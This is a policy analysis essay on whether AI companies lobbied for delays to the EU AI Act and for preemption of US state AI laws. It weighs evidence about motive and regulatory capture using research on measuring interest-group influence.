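A company that needs time to comply should want the start date to depend on *harmonised standards*, technical specifications that turn a general duty, such as managing risk, into steps an engineer can follow. A company that follows them is legally presumed to have complied. Without them, it has to guess what regulators will accept and may have to redo the work later. CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE both asked for 12 months to comply once such tools were available, as we would expect if companies needed time.

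The Commission offered something close to that. Under its proposal, once it declared the standards or other support ready, the duties would have started six months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for products. Without that declaration, they would have started on the dates that are now law. In January CCIA Europe (2026) objected that six months was too short and that a movable date created "considerable legal uncertainty". It wanted fixed dates, although it had earlier requested a movable one.

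A company that wanted certainty would have asked for fixed dates, but so would one that wanted more time or hoped for weaker rules. The dates on offer were the latest that the Commission's proposal allowed, so fixing them could postpone the duties but never bring them forward. An offer of a fixed date in early 2027 would have been a better test. A company that cared mostly about certainty might have accepted it, while the others would have objected.

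Several of those who asked for a delay said openly that they wanted different rules. Meta wrote that a pause would provide "the necessary time to undertake meaningful reforms". DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) is subtitled "a necessary pause to enable real simplification", though it also argues that compliance was unrealistic while standards, guidance and some national authorities were missing. In ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, industry groups asked lawmakers to move products that already have their own safety laws out of the Act's main regime, and to postpone the deadlines through a separate, quicker law.

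That last request could come from either motive. Passing the delay separately would have removed the August deadline and eased the pressure on industry to settle for modest changes. But negotiations over the Omnibus broke down in the spring, as The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* describes, and a company that only needed time had good reason to fear that the deadline would arrive before the amendments passed.

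An organisation can want both weaker rules and a delay without wanting the delay *in order to* get weaker rules. The test is whether it would still have asked for more time if it had known the Act would never change. DIGITALEUROPE probably would have (moderate confidence), since it tied its request to standards that really were missing. For Meta, the prospect of changing the Act was probably decisive, because it gave reform rather than readiness as its reason for a pause. Confidence in this judgement is low, because it depends on one passage in a consultation reply, and "meaningful reforms" could include making the rules clearer.

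These groups' next actions will be more informative. In May CCIA Europe (2026) called the delay "the bare minimum" and pressed the Commission to issue guidance without further delay. A company preparing to comply would want guidance, but one that wasn't preparing could easily ask for it too. If most of the standards come out by early 2027 and the same associations then ask for another postponement, lack of time will seem a much weaker explanation.

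### Three ways to measure influence

Whether the requests worked is a separate question. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), by the political scientist Andreas Dür, reviews three common ways of answering it and recommends combining them because each has different weaknesses.

*Process tracing* can test claims about influence as well as motive. Researchers look for evidence that officials changed course because of what a group told them. This can separate lobbying from other causes, but each case takes a lot of work, and the crucial conversations may have left no record.

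The reputational method, which Dür calls *attributed influence*, is to ask people who was influential. Officials and rival lobbyists often know things that outsiders don't, but they may repeat common opinion, and lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their success to clients or play it down to the public. *Article by article* gives an example from an older dispute over online privacy rules. In a document that came out in court, Google said it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" them. This is strong evidence that Google wanted the delay, but weaker evidence that Google caused it, because staff reporting to their managers like to take credit. It is weaker still as evidence about the AI Act, which is a different law.

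*Preference attainment* compares what a group wanted with what it got. A researcher can apply it to hundreds of decisions, and it can pick up influence exerted in private. But it can't distinguish a group that changed the result from one that was lucky, so it is prone to circular reasoning.

*Article by article* relies mostly on this method. The campaigners compared changes the Commission had proposed with statements from technology companies and their associations. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of the eight changes they examined matched those statements, and concludes that it looked very much as though the industry "did the drafting".

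Starting from the result makes matches easy to find. Suppose ten lobby groups are active, and each has a one in four chance of having asked for something like any given change. If their requests are independent, the chance that at least one group asked for it is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. Out of eight changes, we would expect seven or eight matches even if nobody at the Commission had read any lobbying papers. The campaigners did look beyond the matches in at least one case, and thought that insurers, not technology companies, had been decisive in loosening the rules on automated decisions.

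A fairer comparison starts with the requests. Besides those already described, CCIA wanted the Commission to raise the computing power threshold above which a model counts as a "systemic risk" (Euronews, 2025), and later sought a 12-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Postpone the high-risk duties | Granted, for 12 to 16 months |
| Replace the movable start date with fixed dates | Granted |
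| Pause the duties on general-purpose models | Refused |
| Raise the computing threshold for systemic risk | Not in the Commission's proposal |
| Give companies 12 months' grace on labelling | Four months, for marking by systems already on the market |
| Stop making developers register systems they judge not to be high-risk | Proposed by the Commission, but the final law keeps a simpler form of registration |
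| Move all products with their own safety laws out of the main regime | Granted for machinery only |

Industry did much worse on this list than in the campaigners' comparison. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which is very critical of the final law, describes the proposal to abolish registration as one of the worst and notes that it was stopped. The campaign groups published their comparison in January, when the proposal was still in the text.

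The list doesn't prove that industry had little influence either. Measuring preference attainment requires knowing a group's true preferences, but researchers usually know only its strategic positions. A lobbyist who expects to be bargained down will ask for more than they want and score badly, while one who asks only for what is already likely will score well.

A conclusion about motive can be circular in the same way. *Article by article* calls delay a "tried and tested industry lobbying tactic" that gives large companies time to water down the Act. Meta's reply supports this claim because Meta wrote it before the Commission proposed anything. The match between the request and the result does not, because the two would also match if a company simply needed time. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* page on the dispute lists Google and Meta as not having responded to the allegations,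 but their silence doesn't support the claim either, since large companies ignore many such invitations whether or not the allegations are true.

### Would the EU have delayed anyway?

In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 only one standard had been published. Without the postponement, companies would have had no harmonised standards to follow when they had to start complying in August 2026, so the official reason for the delay was not a pretext invented afterwards.

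The order of events in 2025 also fits this explanation. In June the Commission said it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance weren't ready, as MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) noted. The executives published their letter on 3 July. The next day a Commission spokesperson said "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The standards bodies missed their second deadline in August, and in November the Commission proposed the delay. The letter can't have started the discussion, and it didn't immediately persuade the Commission. But the campaigners describe a year-long lobbying campaign, so earlier requests could have prompted the Commission's openness in June.

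The Commission could have responded to the late standards by writing common specifications itself, or by letting the duties begin and telling national authorities to be lenient at first. It probably preferred postponement partly because it was already pursuing a competitiveness programme. After Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's economy, national leaders called for a "simplification revolution", and the Commission has put forward ten omnibus packages since February 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025, the Parliament approved a delay to rules on companies' sustainability reporting. That delay had nothing to do with missing AI standards, and AI developers had no special stake in it, so the EU was evidently willing to postpone rules without their prompting. But businesses had asked for simplification long before, so a researcher who treats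 the programme as an independent cause may be overlooking their earlier influence.

American pressure is a less convincing explanation for this delay. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive" European regulation in February 2025, and the campaign groups say the Trump administration backed the campaign for a pause. But if American pressure had been decisive, the EU would probably have softened the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to American developers. Instead it left their start date alone and made its biggest exception for machinery, after the party group of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had pressed for cuts on industrial AI. The Commission might still have delayed the high-risk rules as an easy way to please Washington.

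The officials who proposed the delay also benefited from it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo says she thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels gave itself more time. National governments that had been slow to appoint regulators benefited too. If benefiting from a delay proved that someone had planned it, we would have to suspect those governments of missing their deadlines on purpose.

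The change from movable to fixed dates is a better place to look for industry's influence, because we know what the Commission wanted before lawmakers changed it. Several associations asked for the change and got it. At least one government also welcomed fixed dates, so a researcher would need the negotiators' papers to find out whose arguments influenced the change. She should also check the minutes of the standards committees, to which companies send experts, for signs that members deliberately slowed the work.

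The EU would probably have postponed the high-risk duties even if no frontier developer had asked it to. The standards were plainly late, and many other companies and governments wanted a delay, but confidence in this judgement is moderate because the Commission's internal discussions are not public. The judgement applies only to frontier developers and not to business as a whole, whose complaints helped to shape the competitiveness programme.

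### Attempts to bar state laws in the United States

Unlike the EU, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law to postpone, so the dispute there has been over whether states may regulate AI while Congress does not.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate's Byrd rule lets senators strip a budget bill of provisions that have little to do with the budget, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium to make compliance a condition of certain federal broadband money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, called the new funding "a fig leaf" in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The newsletter also reports that 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, urged Congress to drop the provision. The Senate removed it almost unanimously in July.

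Supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so a lasting ban on them still depended on Congress. By May 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte was proposing a deal in which the largest developers would accept federal transparency duties and states would stop passing their own AI laws.

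That month, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* accused opponents of regulation of "running down the clock on a federal framework". The phrase implies that the opponents wanted the delay. Congress had indeed passed no framework. But Congress fails to pass most bills, including many that industry wants, so its inaction is weak evidence that anyone planned the delay.

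The article's own argument weakens the simplest form of the charge. According to the article, the longer the federal government did nothing, the more room states had to pass stronger laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, and the more a federal bill would have to contain to satisfy safety campaigners. Delay in Congress helps opponents of regulation only if something also holds back the states. Opponents may have expected the moratorium to do that and miscalculated, or they may have wanted a light federal law quickly and been unable to agree on one.

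Blocking a specific federal measure would be better evidence of motives than Congress's inaction. In May the White House withdrew, at the last minute, a draft executive order that would have set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models before release. Someone who worked to stop even a voluntary federal scheme would probably not be satisfied by a single national standard. *Transformer* reports that Sacks favoured little or no regulation. This shows a disagreement inside Trump's circle, but not who had the order withdrawn or which companies, if any, wanted it withdrawn.

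### Delay or one national standard

Companies that support preemption usually say they want one set of rules instead of fifty. A company that wanted no rules at all would say the same thing, so the stated reason doesn't show which of these a company wants, but its choices between particular bills might.

| Proposal | A company that wants one standard | A company that wants delay |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on state laws with no federal duties | May accept it as a first step, but keeps asking for a federal law | Supports it and then loses interest |
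| Federal duties that replace state laws | Supports it, even if some duties are costly | Tries to remove the duties and keep the ban |
| A ban that starts only when the federal duties do | Accepts it | Wants the ban to start at once |
| A state law that closely copies other states' laws | Can tolerate it | Opposes it |

Support for the 2025 moratorium is therefore weak evidence of a company's motive. Suppose a company that wants delay would support such a ban with a probability of 0.8, and one that wants a single standard would support it with a probability of 0.6. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3 in favour of delay. Now suppose Congress is considering a federal bill with binding duties, its passage is uncertain, and the same two companies would support it with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. Support for this bill would favour the single-standard explanation by 5 to 1. An endorsement after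 passage looks certain would be much weaker evidence, for the same reasons as in the Medicare case.

Anthropic's behaviour fits a desire for a federal standard better than a desire for delay. The company opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* article by Amodei, when the White House was reportedly already annoyed with it for lobbying against the administration's policies. Its confidential draft bill later combined preemption with duties on the largest developers, though these duties were fairly weak.

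OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2025 it asked the federal government for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation, which would have removed binding duties without replacing them. A year later it endorsed SB 315 and urged other states to pass matching laws. If it had wanted only delay, it would have had little reason to encourage more states to legislate, unless it expected them to do so anyway and wanted them to copy a law it found acceptable.

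The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs a lobbying group, the American Innovators Network, that opposed SB 315. The law applies only to very large developers, so a wish to spare small startups doesn't explain this opposition well. Objections to the new audit requirement or to state laws in general might explain it, but neither would show whether the firm wants a federal law. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has a lobbying arm that came out in favour of SB 315 only after the legislature had passed it, when the group had nothing to lose by supporting it.

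The FRONTIER Act is a better test of all these organisations because it combines preemption of state laws with licensed evaluators and binding standards. Their public statements about it will be of some use, but the amendments they send privately to congressional offices would be more revealing. If a company proposes cheaper ways to meet the Act's duties, it may well want a national standard. If it asks Congress to postpone those duties but bar state laws from the day the bill is signed, it is asking for a period with no rules.

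## What studies of AI industry influence show about motive

If AI companies lobbied for a period with no rules and got one, many researchers would call it regulatory capture. Some would mean that the companies had set out to defeat the public interest, while others would mean only that the companies had influenced the rules and the public was worse off.

### The standard of proof for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for three things from anyone who claims that an industry has captured its regulator:

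1. An account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry acted with the intention of moving it, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

The fact that an industry gained from a rule is not enough to show that it influenced the rule, because officials may have made a mistake, or passed a rule that served the public and happened to suit the industry too. Showing that the industry stood to gain is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss quote the crime novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive."

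They argue against a tradition that the economist George Stigler did much to establish. Stigler wrote in 1975 that a law's "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", which turns circular attribution into a research method. But another economist, Roger Noll, pointed out that practically every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

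Even a revealing document may meet only part of the standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. He wrote that the commission would grow more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things", and that it would be wiser to use it. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it is better evidence of what Olney wanted. Carpenter and Moss argue that it contains only a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome, and no evidence that the commission went on to behave that way.

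Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases, but they think false alarms are far more common. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled the routes each airline could fly in the United States, comes closest to meeting the standard. Even there, they find the proof that airlines deliberately caused the problem "elusive".

Meeting the standard for proving capture would still leave some questions about motive open. A company that lobbies to weaken a rule intends the rule to be weaker, whether it fears lawsuits or sincerely thinks the rule is dangerous. Carpenter and Moss also say that the industry must "knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest, which would seem to exclude the sincere company. On that reading, proof of capture would rule out a sincere belief that the rule is dangerous, but it wouldn't show which selfish motive the company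 had.

Other definitions leave intent out. Carpenter himself gave a looser one on ProMarket, an economics website, describing capture as regulation consistently directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's. He suggested measuring the public interest by the laws Congress has passed. That is hard to do for AI because Congress has passed so few laws on it.

### Counting capture in interviews and news stories

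*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. This definition doesn't require intent, so an industry could capture a regulator without trying to, for instance because officials admired its engineers and came to think like them.

The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways industry can influence policy, could add to it, and said which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. The list may have prompted some of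 these answers, but the agreement about agenda-setting is still striking among people with such different jobs.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, so the study was able to produce evidence against capture. It had no comparable check on claims about motive. Interviewees variously thought that companies wanted profit, a good image, predictable rules or the freedom to develop and release their systems, but the study included no current employees of developers, who might have disputed these views. The views on motive are therefore informed outsiders' opinions, much like the reputational evidence that researchers use to measure lobbying influence.

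The interviews also show how hard the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard is to meet. The experts named 14 public goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. A policy that puts innovation ahead of caution could look like capture to one of these experts and good government to another.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for capture in 100 news stories. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two members of the team read each story and marked any of 27 "mechanisms" of capture they found. The team recorded 249 instances in total. The table gives some of their coding rules, shortened,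 with an innocent explanation for each.

| Mechanism | Coding rule | Innocent conduct that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Communicating with an official "with the goal of influencing decisions" | A company points out a drafting mistake |
| Playing victim | Complaining "that they have been subject to unfair rules" | The rules are unfair |
| Misinterpreting laws | Using an alternative reading or intentional misrepresentation of the law to avoid its requirements | The law is unsettled, and the company's lawyers believe their reading |
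| Ethics washing | Posing as a guardian of ethics or safety "without meaningful actions" | The company is sincere but slow |

Some of these rules include a purpose in the label's definition, so a coder who applies the label has already judged motive. None of the four requires any official to have changed a decision, or the public to have lost anything. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, and one of them told the University of Edinburgh that they couldn't draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power. But they conclude that their findings show "the breadth and depth of regulatory capture", and they headed their public summary with a warning about the industry's "control of narrative and regulation".

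The labels also depended heavily on interpretation. Before discussing their answers, the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 stories and had none in common for 35. Exact agreement is difficult with 27 labels, and the team dropped any label that one coder thought lacked evidence. Still, the choice of stories made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the stories from the forum but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters.

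Coders marked 11 of the 75 Reuters stories "No capture", but they had no label for conduct that would count against a selfish motive, such as asking for a stricter rule. In two cases about copyright and privacy, both coders recorded that a company had disregarded the law, and one added "misinterpret laws" because the company had said publicly that it acted legally. A company that had obeyed the law would have said the same, so the claim is almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

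The team handled another case better. The French developer Mistral had partnered with Helsing, a German defence company, reportedly to build closer ties with the German government. One coder marked this as economic coercion of a government. The team then restricted that label to explicit threats and removed it from the story. The counts would be much better evidence if more of the labels depended on visible acts such as explicit threats.

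Their most useful finding is that, apart from attempts to shape public debate, the stories most often described companies breaking existing laws or stretching their meaning. Regulators could act on such conduct without knowing the companies' motives.

### Inferring purpose from what companies build and write

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that techniques for protecting privacy or safety can also protect companies from regulation, either by moving an activity outside a law's reach or by influencing what future laws require. They compare how companies present six techniques or practices, including encryption, synthetic data and safety evaluations, with how each affects regulation.

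Their best example is a document Google sent the EU in 2021. In *federated learning*, a model learns from data that stays on users' devices, so the company never collects it in one place. Google told the EU that prioritising techniques like this would make it difficult to comply with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets, or to give regulators direct access to the data. This is strong evidence that Google used a privacy technology to argue against a rule, but not that it invented the technology for that purpose. Its researchers had published the method by 2017, four years before the Commission proposed the Act, although they may have had older privacy laws in mind.

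Yew and Judge say that they aren't calling the techniques ineffective, and they note that calling an argument a pretext can depend on the speaker's intentions. Their wording is less cautious elsewhere. They describe an "ulterior function", and their statement that companies use encryption "in attempts to" move data outside privacy law implies a purpose. They also selected techniques that could weaken regulation, so none of their six cases could have counted against the theory. Comparing countries would be a fairer test. If a company encrypts messages just as widely where the law gives it no advantage for doing so, the legal advantage probably wasn't decisive.

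Later conduct can sometimes test whether a company's stated reason was sincere. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 argument that the immaturity of AI evaluations was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A company sincerely worried about immature evaluations could have written this, and so could one that wanted to delay regulation. But the sincere company should accept compulsory evaluations once they improve. Two years later Anthropic supported compulsory outside evaluations in Massachusetts, which is modest evidence that the earlier objection was sincere.

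The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* applies a similar test to the whole industry, with a less flattering result. Companies had welcomed cooperation with government on safety, but when California proposed SB 1047, a narrow bill, "large parts of the tech industry" fought it. The test is reasonable because a company that wants oversight should eventually support some particular form of it. But the test has to be applied to each company separately. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed testing agreements with the federal government, yet OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

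In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of *information capture*, in which companies gain an advantage by giving regulators more technical material than anyone else can. Their design could have produced evidence against this suspicion. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments to American federal agencies, and to sort those sources by type. The comments responded to 40 proposed rules or requests for information on AI. A study of the food industry had also led the researchers to expect that businesses would cite their own work more than others did.

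The comments fit neither expectation. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite themselves. These results count against information capture through public comments, although companies can also give officials information in private. They are weaker evidence about AI developers in particular, because the business group included any company that submitted a comment.

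Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what effect commenters intended their citations to have. Yet they say that citing so little evidence conflicts with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", and that those calls are potentially a delaying tactic. If many citations would have suggested an attempt to overwhelm regulators, and few suggest an attempt to delay them, the number of citations can't show whether companies are acting in good faith. Testing for delay requires a separate prediction, for example that the companies that cite least also ask agencies to wait most often.

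The discussion also says that businesses most often refer to their own research, which conflicts with the paper's figures. In those figures, 40 per cent of the works that universities cited were their own, compared with 16 per cent for businesses.

### Accusations of capture as an argument against rules

Opponents of regulation make accusations of capture too, as Sacks did against Anthropic. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these accusations, particularly those from companies that would benefit from fewer rules. They cite posts by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others. The doubt is reasonable, but benefit doesn't prove motive here either. An investor in startups would lose money if large developers captured a licensing system, so it would have good reason to complain whether or not the attempt was real.

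Legal scholars make a version of the argument that doesn't depend on any company's motive. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes most laws written specifically for new technologies, partly because "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" are likely to shape them. He would rely on general law instead, including ordinary lawsuits over harm. A developer that mainly wanted to avoid liability would be unlikely to choose that alternative, so his position is not simply the industry's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar case against a central AI regulator and adds that capture "need not be a corrupt" process. It also raises concerns about established groups whose interests AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry.

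Carpenter and Moss reply to this kind of argument that regulation can be partly captured and still leave the public better off than no regulation, so the risk of capture is not enough to justify abandoning a rule. They add that an industry can also capture policy by weakening rules, which they call *corrosive capture*. They mention federal banking agencies that stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks in the 1990s and early 2000s. Someone who says that large developers are behind an AI law therefore needs the same three kinds of evidence as someone who says that they are behind its preemption.

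The accusers' other positions can help show whether they are worried about capture. People who fear that large companies will write the rules should object less to a law that exempts small ones. Illinois's SB 315 is such a law, but the lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. People with that fear should also welcome the remedies that Wei and colleagues recommend, such as more technical expertise in government and more disclosure of companies' contacts with officials.

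### Whether motive matters

Many of these disputes would be unnecessary if motives made no practical difference. A legislator considering compulsory audits needs to know what they would cost, what they would reveal and how companies might evade them. A hidden safety problem is equally dangerous whether the developer concealed it out of greed, fear or embarrassment, and better-informed officials and public lobbying records would help in all three cases. Proof of intent can also take decades to emerge, as it did with tobacco, and people may be harmed in the meantime. Some critics go further and say competition makes motives irrelevant, because a developer that sacrificed profit for principle would lose its investors and fall behind.

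Predictions about how developers will respond to incentives already contain assumptions about their motives. The AI Act, for example, exempts many open-source systems from its rules. Suppose ten developers release open models, three mainly to qualify for the exemption and seven to attract outside researchers. If the EU ended the exemption, the three would probably stop and the seven would probably continue. All ten benefit from the exemption today, so an EU official who looked only at who benefits couldn't predict how many would stop.

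Motive matters most when a company's commitments are voluntary. If a law requires an audit and a regulator enforces it, the company's reasons for cooperating make little difference. A promise that no one can enforce lasts only as long as the company's reasons for keeping it, so the public has to judge what those reasons are.

The law considers motive in some cases and ignores it in others. Many whistleblower laws forbid a company to dismiss an employee for reporting a danger but allow it to dismiss the same person for poor work, so the case depends on the company's reason for the dismissal. In a fraud case, a court has to decide whether someone meant to deceive, but not whether they did it to get rich or to save the business. American antitrust law gives lobbying unusually strong protection. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a publicity campaign that railways had run to get laws passed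 against their trucking competitors. It held that such a campaign doesn't break antitrust law, even if its purpose is to destroy a competitor, unless the lobbying is a sham. If a researcher proved that a developer had backed an AI bill only to hurt startups, voters might well care, but the startups would probably have no antitrust case.
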